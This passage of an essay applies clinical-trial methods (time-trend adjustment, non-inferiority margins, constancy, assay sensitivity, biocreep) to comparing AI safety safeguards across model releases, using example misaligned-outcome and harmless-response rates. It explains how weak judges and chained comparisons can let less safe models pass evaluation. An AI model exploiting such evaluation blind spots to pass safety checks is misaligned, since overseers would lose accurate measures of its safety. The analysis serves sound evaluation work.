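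For AI models, treatment 1 could be an existing safeguard tested on both generations, and treatment 2 a new one tested only on the latest. OpenAI's results for its confirmation policy provide a rough check on whether equal trends are realistic. The rate of misaligned outcomes with the policy fell from 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Sol's rate without the policy was 18.8%. From these three rates, the method predicts that Astra's rate without the policy would be 13.8% using percentage points, or 7.6% using log-odds. OpenAI also tested Astra without the policy, and the actual rate was 3.4%.

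The prediction is too high on both scales because Astra improved much more without the policy than with it. This is likely to happen often. When developers train a new model to do what an old safeguard made its predecessor do, the untreated version improves more than the treated one. The adjustment then overestimates the new model's untreated failure rate, which makes any new safeguard look more effective than it is.

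*Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) describes one of the more flexible methods for platform trials, called the Time Machine. It divides a trial into equal intervals and assumes that control results in neighbouring intervals are similar. This assumption suits gradual change in a patient population better than the abrupt changes that can occur between model releases.

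In a revised draft of June 2026, the FDA says the main comparison should generally use only patients who could have received the drug but were assigned to the control group during the same period. It warns that earlier controls can bias the result even after an adjustment for time, and would accept them only in rare circumstances. Companies should also agree on any use of earlier controls before the trial starts, so that nobody can add them because the new controls did badly.

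### No worse than the last one

Developers also use earlier models to support the more modest claim that a new release is no less safe than the one it replaces. Medicine has a formal version of this called a non-inferiority comparison. Researchers choose a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, and conclude that a new treatment is non-inferior if the 95% interval for the difference excludes any larger loss.

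EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that when researchers compare a new treatment with an established one, they usually want to show that the new one works at all. They rely on old trials for evidence that the established treatment beats a placebo. This depends on the constancy assumption, that the established treatment's effect now is similar to its effect in those trials.

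Suppose a developer's filter cut the rate of unsafe answers from 30% to 10% when it was introduced. Attackers have since learned to get around it, and on the latest model the rate is 30% without a filter, 28% with the old filter and 29% with a new one. A large enough test comparing only the two filters would show that the new one is non-inferior within a three-point margin. If the developer assumed that the old filter still lowered the rate by 20 points, they would conclude that the new one lowers it by nearly 20 points, when it actually lowers it by one.

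The EMA suggests a stricter margin when some violation of constancy is expected but acceptable. It considers a three-arm trial, which compares both treatments with a placebo, scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. A third arm is easier to justify in AI testing, because running a model without any filter in a closed test usually harms nobody. Testers should include the unfiltered model as a third arm unless it is dangerous to run.

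A poor test also makes non-inferiority easier to show, because it lacks what the EMA calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. If an earlier model's true unsafe rate is 10% and a new model's is 20%, but the judge catches only a tenth of unsafe answers and flags no safe ones, the measured rates will be 1% and 2%. The new model will appear to be within the three-point margin although it gives unsafe answers twice as often. The same weakness would tend to hide a real improvement, so developers who need to show one have more reason to fix the test than those who only need to show that nothing got worse.

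If a developer allows a loss of up to three points and compares each release only with its predecessor, every release can pass the non-inferiority test while the losses add up to a serious decline. Medical statisticians call this biocreep.

| Release | Safe responses | Loss from previous release | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – |
| First successor | 93% | 2 points | 2 points |
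| Second successor | 91% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third successor | 89% | 2 points | 6 points |

All three successors pass, yet the rate of unsafe responses has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%. Better measurement wouldn't prevent this. With about 7,000 separate prompts per model, the test would be precise enough to show, correctly, that each of the three losses was under three points.

Anthropic's harmless response rates show how easily this could happen. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and the drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would each have been within a two-point margin, but the combined drop would have exceeded it.

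Developers can fix this by comparing each release with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor. In the example, the second successor would fail because it is four points below the original. If a later release is clearly safer than the reference, the developer should make that release the new reference, so the next model can't lose the improvement and still pass. The developer shouldn't replace the reference with a less safe model just because it is more recent.
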